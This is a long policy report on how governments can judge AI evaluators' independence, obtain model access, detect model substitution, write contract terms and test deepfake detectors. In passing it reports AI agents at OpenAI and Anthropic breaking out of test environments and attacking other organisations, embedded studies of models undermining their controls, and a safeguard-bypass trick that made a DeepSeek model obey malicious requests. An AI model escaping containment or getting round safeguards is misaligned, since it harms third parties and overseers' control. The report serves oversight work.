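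The common fund would be the easiest part to copy for AI. A ministry could require every bidder to pay testing costs into an account the ministry controls, and then choose the tester itself. A lottery among five qualified organisations, several of which already work with the vendor, is less useful than one among dozens of engineering firms, but it still takes the choice of tester away from the vendor. Repeat checks depend on access. A second team can rerun a test of a public chatbot within hours if the vendor keeps the same version available, but it needs the vendor to give it access to internal systems.

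Gujarat also had a legal limit for particulates and a regulator that could close a plant. AI mostly lacks both. Without a legal limit, two honest evaluators can measure the same refusal rate and disagree about whether it is acceptable. Even an honest report may change nothing if nobody can penalise the vendor. In an interview for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She wants companies to have a duty to fix what the testers find.

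A checker can publish severe findings about the vendor that pays it. Huawei funded the British centre that inspected its equipment, and the centre still reported serious problems. But British officials oversaw that centre, and most AI evaluators have no similar oversight.

### The 737 MAX certificate

A relying state could trust a foreign government instead of a vendor, but whether this avoids the problem depends on who did the foreign government's checking.

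In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft but has long delegated much of the detailed work to the manufacturers' employees. Boeing paid the people who approved parts of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. The aircraft had a new flight-control function, MCAS, which could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and FAA staff did not fully understand the change. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017. Authorities elsewhere accepted the certificate, generally after a limited review of their own, under agreements meant to avoid duplicate work. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

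The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees who did the FAA's work. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

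Delegation is not always a mistake. American regulators relied on it for decades while flying became very safe, and Boeing's deception might have fooled a fully public inspectorate too. But the foreign authorities had a certificate in the FAA's name and could not easily see how much of it depended on the judgement of Boeing employees. They could still refuse the aircraft. China grounded it two days before the United States did, and after the FAA cleared it again in November 2020, Europe's regulator took two more months to finish its own review.

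An official who receives another government's AI certificate can ask which findings that government produced itself and which it took from the vendor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Such *embedded evaluators* can watch a model during training and talk to the people who build it, instead of testing only the finished product.

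The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and concedes that there is no settled way to fund such work and no standard for what evaluators may see or report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although the company thinks pooled or government money would be better. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it will be judging a company that is both its client and its supplier. A firm of Accenture's size does not need Anthropic's fees to survive, but the managers who run the contract may well want to keep it.

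In October, six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, also began working inside Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) notes that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR team to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic gives up any veto over the team's reports but may require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

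Giving up the veto was a real change. Five days later, METR published a review that it had agreed to under older terms. Those terms, set out at the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), let Anthropic block the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But even an unused veto can make evaluators more cautious, and readers have no way to measure that effect.

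Another METR assessment shows how a checker with inside access can notice what outsiders cannot see from a public report. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR compared this statement with the private version of the same report. The private central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

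But outsiders could not check METR's work because Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence. The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A smaller state with less to offer Anthropic is unlikely to get a better answer.

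An evaluator can partly make up for redactions by stating whether they affect its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that METR's conclusions did not depend on anything important that METR had to leave out, except where noted. Readers can't check this without seeing the omitted material, so the statement is useful only to those who trust METR.

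On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody had forced OpenAI to make these arrangements.

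The terms differ among the four. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This protects OpenAI from gossip and mistakes, but an employee who reveals a problem to Apollo cannot be sure the public will hear about it.

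Goodfire's work is aimed mainly at OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down. A state that relies on Goodfire's findings should read them as useful technical advice to OpenAI rather than as an independent verdict.

Brundage and colleagues propose stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. Standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and people moving between companies and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms. They call for urgent work on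 ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check. They would allow public reports to be redacted, but company boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full text.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already has rules on conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods. But each company still writes its own rules, and an evaluator that finds them too weak can only refuse the work or complain in public.

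### An industry standards body

In September 2026, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. According to Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, the talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that American brokerage firms fund through fees. It can fine or expel members and answers to a government regulator.

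Shared funding would make an evaluator less dependent on any single vendor but still dependent on the industry, whose members all benefit from a test that they can pass and that newcomers find expensive. In American finance, the government regulator is there to prevent this. Curi reports that the White House prefers that AI companies find ways to police themselves, so the new body might have no regulator overseeing it.

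Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies test each other's models. Unlike a paid evaluator, a rival gains from finding faults, so its approval would be more credible, but its criticism would be less credible unless someone else could reproduce it. Curi reports that some people think these companies compete too fiercely for the idea to work.

### CAISSI and the White House

The American government has a testing centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Vendors do not pay CAISSI to approve their models, which removes one conflict of interest, but the centre works for the country that supplies the models.

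Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's officials. An unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two former officials who said the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. The centre had no permanent leader, after one director had lasted days and the next a few months. It had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

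Critics fear that the White House could have findings altered or toned down to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and neither gives an example of a changed result. The halt in publication matters more to a foreign government than who the centre reports to, because the government cannot learn from unpublished tests. It also cannot tell whether the centre is withholding bad results or has lost the staff to write them up.

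In September 2025 the centre, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance and called it dangerous to rely on foreign AI. American AI is also foreign to a country such as Kenya, which raises the question of what an American test of a Chinese model is worth to it.

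The Kenyan official should judge the measurement separately from the choice of what to measure. The 94 per cent figure is fairly good evidence, because DeepSeek's models are open-weight. DeepSeek or anyone else with the hardware could run a similar test, so a government that invented the figure would risk exposure. The choice of questions is more open to political influence. The centre measured how often models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party but ran no matching test for claims favoured by Washington, which a buyer would also need to assess political bias.

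What the centre publishes about American models also matters. If it releases results only when a Chinese model does badly, a third country will see accurate reports that all favour the same supplier. The same caution applies to a Chinese government test of an American model. If the two governments agree on a weakness in a model, or if either warns about a model from its own country, the Kenyan official can give the finding much more weight. Kenya can also put the same Swahili questions to both models, which neither superpower is likely to do for it.

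### Whether only insiders can do the work

In response to concerns about independence, companies and evaluators told Curi that the AI research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to judge what models can do. A strict rule against past ties to these companies could leave the work to people who would miss the problems.

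An evaluator's access matters as much as its skill. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally long before release, and these risks depend on how well its staff monitor the models. Apollo sells evaluation services and would gain from a rule that required embedded evaluators, but its argument holds up without relying on Apollo's word, because a tester who sees only the finished model cannot inspect what happened earlier.

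Critics answer that the insiders are too close to the companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away whatever authority it has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

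Evaluators need deep knowledge and inside access, but that is no reason for the vendor to choose them, pay them or decide what they publish. In Gujarat the same auditors gave more truthful readings once the plants no longer hired them. However, friendships and marriages between evaluators and company staff would still create conflicts of interest if evaluators were paid from pooled money, or chosen by lottery from a handful of organisations that share offices with the companies. Disclosure and cooling-off periods help somewhat. Training evaluators who have never worked near the companies would help more, but it will take years.

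For now, a relying state may have to accept evaluators with close ties to vendors and look for checks that do not depend on those ties. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that repeatable tests matter alongside access and expertise, according to EconoTimes. If METR publishes a test that a university in Accra can rerun on the public model, the university can check at least that part of METR's findings without any contacts in the AI industry.

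### Four questions for an evaluator's report

An official assessing an evaluator can ask who pays it, who appoints it, who controls what it publishes, and who can dismiss it. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is a good case for trying these questions because it has published unusually full terms for its work at OpenAI.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI does cover the computing costs and provide devices and a temporary workspace.

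OpenAI agreed to work with Transluce, which will mainly review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour but can also run some tests itself. OpenAI must approve each member of the evaluation team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

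**Who controls publication?** Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if the removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete version goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce does not mention any government that will receive it.

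**Who can dismiss the evaluator?** The pilot lasts six weeks from early December 2026, and Transluce does not say whether OpenAI may end it early. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. OpenAI hardly needs the right to dismiss the evaluator, because the two sides intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. If the pilot report is ready before they settle them, OpenAI can read it and then decide how much access to offer next time.

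A ministry could reasonably use the finished report to judge OpenAI's testing methods and its released models. It should draw no conclusion about an internal model from a lack of alarming findings, since Transluce would not have been free to publish them.

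## Getting and keeping access to the model

Evaluators work inside OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' permission. The European Union is a market of about 450 million people and has a new AI law, but in 2026 it spent five months trying to get Anthropic's Mythos models for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Anthropic did not control the decision for part of that time.

### The EU and Mythos, April to September 2026

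When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the company alone chose who could use the model. It picked mostly American companies and government agencies, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that by 12 May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with the company and still had no access. Anthropic may not have been free to grant it, because Washington opposed wider access on security grounds. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested to Schaefer that another reason was that the EU's AI Office lacked the British testers' track record. OpenAI was already sharing a cybersecurity model with the Commission.

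At the end of May, after Commission officials had travelled to San Francisco, Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official confirmed the agency had no active access yet. The same article notes that the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model, which means some of the delay was on Europe's side. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* adds that the two sides were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to European systems when European bodies used Mythos.

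On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small group of security partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

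*Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some organisations kept the older Mythos Preview, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco. It lists ENISA among those cut off, but ENISA had no active access at the start of June, so it probably lost an offer of access rather than a working account. European officials now had to negotiate with Washington. *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the British prime minister's office asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one.

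The US government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, to seek out and repair security weaknesses, and to help with standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 came back only for a set of American organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners. ENISA now needed Anthropic's consent for access and, in practice, Washington's.

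On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. According to an unnamed insider, the British institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* says neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration ENISA received. OpenAI gave ENISA its new model, GPT-6 Astra, within about a week of release.

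### Whether the order was a "kill switch"

Politicians across Europe treated the June order as proof that Washington could and would cut them off. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, described the order as the first effective use of an American "kill switch". The most careful reply is *The Anthropic episode* by Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, who thinks the order was a security measure carried out with the wrong legal tool.

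Christakis starts from press reports that the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans. If officials wanted that, they had no quick way to order it. No American agency can recall AI software as it might recall a drug. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is meant for directing production, not stopping it. Export controls were available immediately, but they apply to foreigners. Christakis concludes that the wording about foreign nationals resulted from the use of export controls, and he notes that Americans lost the models too.

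Christakis does not defend the way the government acted. The rule shut out a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. The government reportedly gave Anthropic ninety minutes and did not disclose its evidence or warn its allies. The evidence may also have been weak. It was a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Christakis cites a New York Times report that some officials involved later thought the Amazon document misleading.

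Christakis is persuasive about the order of 12 June, but his argument explains less of what followed, because Mythos 5 returned to American organisations first and ENISA waited another ten weeks. And the next order might cut off only foreigners. Americans lost access in June because Anthropic could not tell who was American. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A vendor with such controls could obey a similar order and keep serving its American customers.

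A state that relies on the model should make the same preparations whichever interpretation of the order is right. If the order was a security measure, another could follow whenever someone finds a serious way around a model's safeguards, and being an ally will not protect the state from it.

### Agreement, purchase contract and law

A voluntary agreement is the quickest route if the vendor is willing, as the week's wait for GPT-6 Astra shows. But the vendor decides which version the tester gets, for what purpose and for how long. It also tends to choose testers it already respects, which puts a state with no testers at a disadvantage. After the June order, Anthropic promised the US government early access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power, but it made no such promise to other governments. They can read Anthropic's summary of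 one American test, which says that researchers at the US testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

A purchase contract gives the buyer an enforceable right to what it specifies. Testing is rarely too expensive. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* gives the Glasswing price as $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it writes. At those prices, a test of 2,000 questions averaging 500 tokens, with answers averaging 1,000, costs $275. However, a contract does not bind the vendor's home government. Anthropic's customers had contracts on 12 June, and the order overrode them.

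The third route is a law that requires the vendor to give access to its model. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act does this for *general-purpose* models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission may evaluate a model to check whether the vendor is obeying the Act if the information already demanded from the vendor is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

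The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can request access through an API (an interface that lets other software query the model) or through other technical means, including source code. Its request must give the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline, and the fine for refusing. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. A further regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how companies must grant access and how the Commission picks its experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS noted that the draft regulation allowed the Commission to demand a model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and access to the machines that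 host it.

The Commission could not enforce any of this before 2 August. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that in May the Commission's spokesman said it would use the new powers to get access to Mythos if necessary. ENISA got access less than six weeks after the powers took effect. The threat may have helped, but the Commission has not said whether it did, and ENISA's tests depend on an agreement with Anthropic.

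The powers have other limits. Evaluations need skilled people, and the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36. The Act also exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers what happens in a company's own tests. Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its requests for information, and cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. European law also cannot cancel an American export order. If Washington forbade a vendor to share a model, the Commission could fine the vendor for withholding it but would still not get access.

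California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure instead of access. It applies most fully to frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, they must publish a report that lists the model's intended uses and supported languages, summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, and states the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

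*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the logic of California's law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while giving public bodies powers to check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Anyone abroad can read the published reports for free. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A health chatbot that recommends a fatal dose to one patient falls far below that threshold. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details, and incident reports go to California, not to the country where the harm occurred.

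### What a small market can enforce

Suppose a country of five million people copies Article 92 and its fines. A vendor with worldwide revenue of $20 billion earns $3 million a year in profit there. The maximum fine would be $600 million, or 200 years of local profit. The vendor would leave the country rather than pay more than the market is worth to it, and if it has no office or bank account there, the government has nothing to seize. The European fine is credible because a vendor would lose far more by leaving Europe than by opening its model to a few inspectors.

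A small state can still enforce demands that vendors can easily meet. It could require anyone selling AI to public bodies to file the documents they already publish under SB 53, with a signed statement that these describe the version on offer. It can also regulate the hospitals, banks and ministries on its own territory, which cannot leave. For example, if it forbids hospitals to use a chatbot that nobody has tested in the national languages, the vendor has a commercial reason to allow the test. As a customer, the state can withhold payment. Several states bargaining together could demand more.

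### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Patients may be using a different system from the one a tester was given access to. For example, Fable 5 returned on 1 July under the same name but with a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the new classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also flags more harmless programming requests. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An official who tested Fable 5 on 10 June would have tested different safeguards, and some answers after 1 July came from Opus 4.8 instead.

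Anthropic announced these changes. A vendor could also change a model without telling customers, for example by serving a compressed copy to save money or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. Researchers call this *model substitution*. A ministry has four main ways to guard against it.

| Method | What it can prove | Whom the ministry must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated test questions | That answers to these questions have changed noticeably | The vendor, not to treat test questions differently |
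| Version notice | That the vendor made a particular statement | The vendor, to tell the truth |
| Cryptographic commitment | That a file shown later is the same as the original | The vendor, to run that file; whoever inspects it |
| Hardware attestation | That a particular program ran on a genuine chip | The chip maker, whoever checked the program, and whoever has the machine |

For the first method, the ministry keeps a private list of questions and asks them every month. With 200 questions, a fall in the refusal rate from 90 to 80 per cent would be hard to explain by chance, but chance could easily explain a fall to 87 per cent. Staff should send the questions from ordinary accounts and mix them with everyday ones, since a vendor could give a known test account better service.

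Statistical comparison can pick up smaller differences. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the original weights of Meta's open-weight Llama models with 31 commercial services that claimed to run them. Eleven of the services gave a measurably different pattern of answers. A provider may have compressed the model or set it up differently, so this does not prove fraud, but a customer who relied on tests of the original would have been relying on the wrong results. A ministry buying a closed model has no original to test against, so it can only compare the service's answers over time, which would miss a substitution that began on the first day.

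A vendor can make a model substitution harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested existing checks against several kinds of concealment. Checks that used only the text of the answers were weak when the vendor served a compressed copy of the model or replaced only some of the answers. The probabilities that a model assigns to each word gave stronger evidence, but vendors often do not reveal them.

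A version notice is useful only if the name in it always refers to the same model. Many vendors offer both a dated version and a general name that points to the newest version, and a ministry should buy the dated one. The notice should also cover the filters and standing instructions.

A *cryptographic commitment* lets a ministry check whether a vendor has altered a model's file. The vendor runs the file containing the model's weights through a public formula that produces a short string of characters, called a hash, and gives the hash to the ministry. Changing a single number in the file would change the hash, so if an inspector later gets the same hash from the vendor's file, nobody has altered it. But the vendor could still use a different model to answer users. Mathematical proofs can show that an answer came from the committed model without revealing the weights, but they take a lot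 of computing. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to produce one proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards.

With *hardware attestation*, a chip records which program it has loaded and signs the record with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a related use that would suit a ministry with secret test questions. The vendor supplies its model, the ministry supplies its questions, and both sides inspect the program that will run the test. The chip keeps each side's material hidden from the other and releases only the results. Recent AI chips can already do this.

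The Board warns that the method is unlikely to withstand every attack a state could mount, and the attacker need not be a state. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that equipment costing under $1,000 could be used to extract signing keys from widely used processors. The attack required physical access to the machine, which the vendor or its cloud provider always has. Even a perfect attestation would show only which model ran. According to the Board, nobody can yet examine a frontier model's inner workings well enough to prove to others how it will behave.

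Some experts told the Board they expected stronger hardware for checking claims between rival states to cost tens of millions of dollars and take two years to reach production at scale, while others thought it was impossible. A health ministry does not need to wait to find out who is right, because monthly questions to the model and a dated version will catch most careless changes, and a contract can make deliberate ones expensive for the vendor.

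### Contract terms for a relying state

These five terms would cover the health ministry's chatbot. The ministry's lawyers would have to adapt the wording and time limits.

1. Version. "The vendor will supply the dated version named in this contract, with the filters and settings listed in the annex. If another model answers a request, the vendor will mark the answer and name that model."
2. Notice of change. "The vendor will give 60 days' notice before changing the model, filters or settings, and will keep the old version running for 30 days beside the new one. It may tighten a safeguard at once in an emergency, but must tell the ministry within 24 hours what it changed."
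3. Test rights. "The ministry and anyone it appoints may test the service at any time, from any account and without warning, and may publish the results. The vendor will not suspend accounts for this testing or train its models on the questions. Twice a year it will let the ministry's testers switch the filters off under supervision."
4. Incident reports. "The vendor will tell the ministry within 72 hours when it learns that this model has caused serious harm in any country, or that someone has found a way round a safeguard listed in the annex."
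5. Exit. "The ministry may switch the service off at any time. If the vendor breaks these terms, or any government's order interrupts the service, the ministry may end the contract, recover what it has paid for unused service, and take its records in a format that other systems can read. The vendor will tell the ministry about such an order as soon as the law allows."

The overlap in the second term lets the ministry put the same questions to both versions before patients depend on the new one. The third term mentions suspended accounts because testers have to type dangerous requests to check refusals, and these look like misuse in the vendor's monitoring. The tester should also ask how long the vendor keeps the questions. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get round the safeguards. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves the vendor with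 a copy of any test questions the ministry wanted to keep secret.

The last term cannot make a vendor disobey its own government. It can only limit what the ministry loses.

A large vendor will probably offer a small ministry its standard contract and decline to negotiate. The ministry should then push hardest for the terms that the vendor can most easily grant, which are the dated version and the right to test and publish. A local company that resells the model may be more flexible, although it can promise only what the vendor has promised it. If the vendor refuses even to let a customer publish test results, the ministry should give the vendor's safety figures less weight.

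### What to do when the vendor refuses access

A ministry that cannot test a model properly can still use it for tasks where mistakes do little harm. The chatbot could give clinic opening hours, book appointments and draft leaflets for a nurse to correct, while questions about doses go to a telephone line. But the ministry loses much of what it wanted the chatbot for, and some patients and nurses will instead ask about doses on a free chatbot on their phones, which the ministry can neither test nor filter.

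Another option is to deploy in stages and use the first stage as a test. Suppose one clinic uses the chatbot for 500 conversations, and nurses read every answer before the patient does and find no dangerous ones. The true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent (as a rule of thumb, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is three divided by the number of conversations). Across 200,000 conversations a year, that would be up to 1,200 dangerous answers. If the nurses review 3,000 conversations and still find none, the limit falls to 0.1 per cent, or up to 200 a year. Reviewing 3,000 conversations at five minutes each would take 250 hours of nurses' time, and the ministry would have to repeat at least some of the reviews whenever the vendor changed the model.

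Buying from two vendors protects against a dispute with one of them. ENISA already had a cybersecurity model from OpenAI when it got access to Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). But both companies are American, so a single order from the US government could cut off access to both models. The bank BNP Paribas instead expanded its partnership with the French company Mistral.

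An open-weight model gives a government the most control. A ministry can store a copy, record its hash and test it for as long as it likes, and the results remain valid until the ministry changes something. No export order can delete the copy. The ministry must pay for the machines and the people to run them, and if it rents the machines from an American cloud company, the US government can still interrupt the service. It must also add its own safeguards, because a downloaded model doesn't include services like the classifiers on Anthropic's servers that provided much of Fable 5's protection.

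An open model may also be less capable, but this can matter less for routine work than officials fear. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models, and questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost. In Anthropic's own tests after the June order, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic wanted to show that Fable 5 was not unusual in finding them, so its choice of test deserves some suspicion. A ministry can make its own comparison by asking nurses to judge both models' answers to the same 200 patient questions, without telling them which model wrote each answer.

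## Testing a detector of AI-generated content

A small office can test a detector without the vendor's cooperation. It needs an ordinary account and a set of files whose origin it knows, and it can make the genuine and fake files itself. Few other claims about AI are this easy to check, but governments have previously bought detection equipment without testing it, including bomb detectors that did not work.

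### How detectors learn

Unlike a watermark checker, a detector has to find traces that a generator left by accident. Early researchers chose these traces by hand, looking for odd blinking or warped faces, according to *LITE* (2026). Most developers now train a neural network on a large collection of files labelled "real" or "generated". Training repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce its errors, so that generated files come to score higher than real ones. A threshold, often 50 per cent, turns the score into a verdict. Users can reliably read the score as a probability only if the vendor has calibrated it on material like theirs.

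*Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) explains that video detectors differ in the traces they use. Some analyze the faint noise a generator leaves in each frame, while others measure how the picture changes between frames. Many reuse a general-purpose vision network and train only a small classifier on top. The newest use models that handle both images and language, which can judge whether a scene makes sense and explain the verdict in words.

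Because the network finds its own clues, it can learn irrelevant ones. If the genuine training videos have one frame rate and the fakes another, the network can score well by detecting the frame rate. Liu and colleagues attribute the scores above 97 per cent on older test sets partly to such shortcuts.

### Why detectors fail on unfamiliar files

A new generator leaves different traces from older ones. The Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* describes how a tool trained to recognise AI-made images rated a screenshot from a fake Putin video as probably real, because nobody had trained it on face swaps. Messaging apps and social networks also compress files, which discards the fine detail that contains many of the traces.

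Liu and colleagues measured the two effects separately. They ran four detectors on an older public test set, on new videos before any compression, and on the same new videos after up to 30 rounds of simulated social-media compression. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine video, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Skyra-RL, which uses a language model, fell from 0.74 on the older set to 0.63 on the new videos before compression. WaveRep, which relies on fine noise, fell only from 0.98 to 0.93, but after five rounds of compression its AUC was close to 0.5. D3 was unharmed by compression but weak throughout, with an AUC near 0.69.

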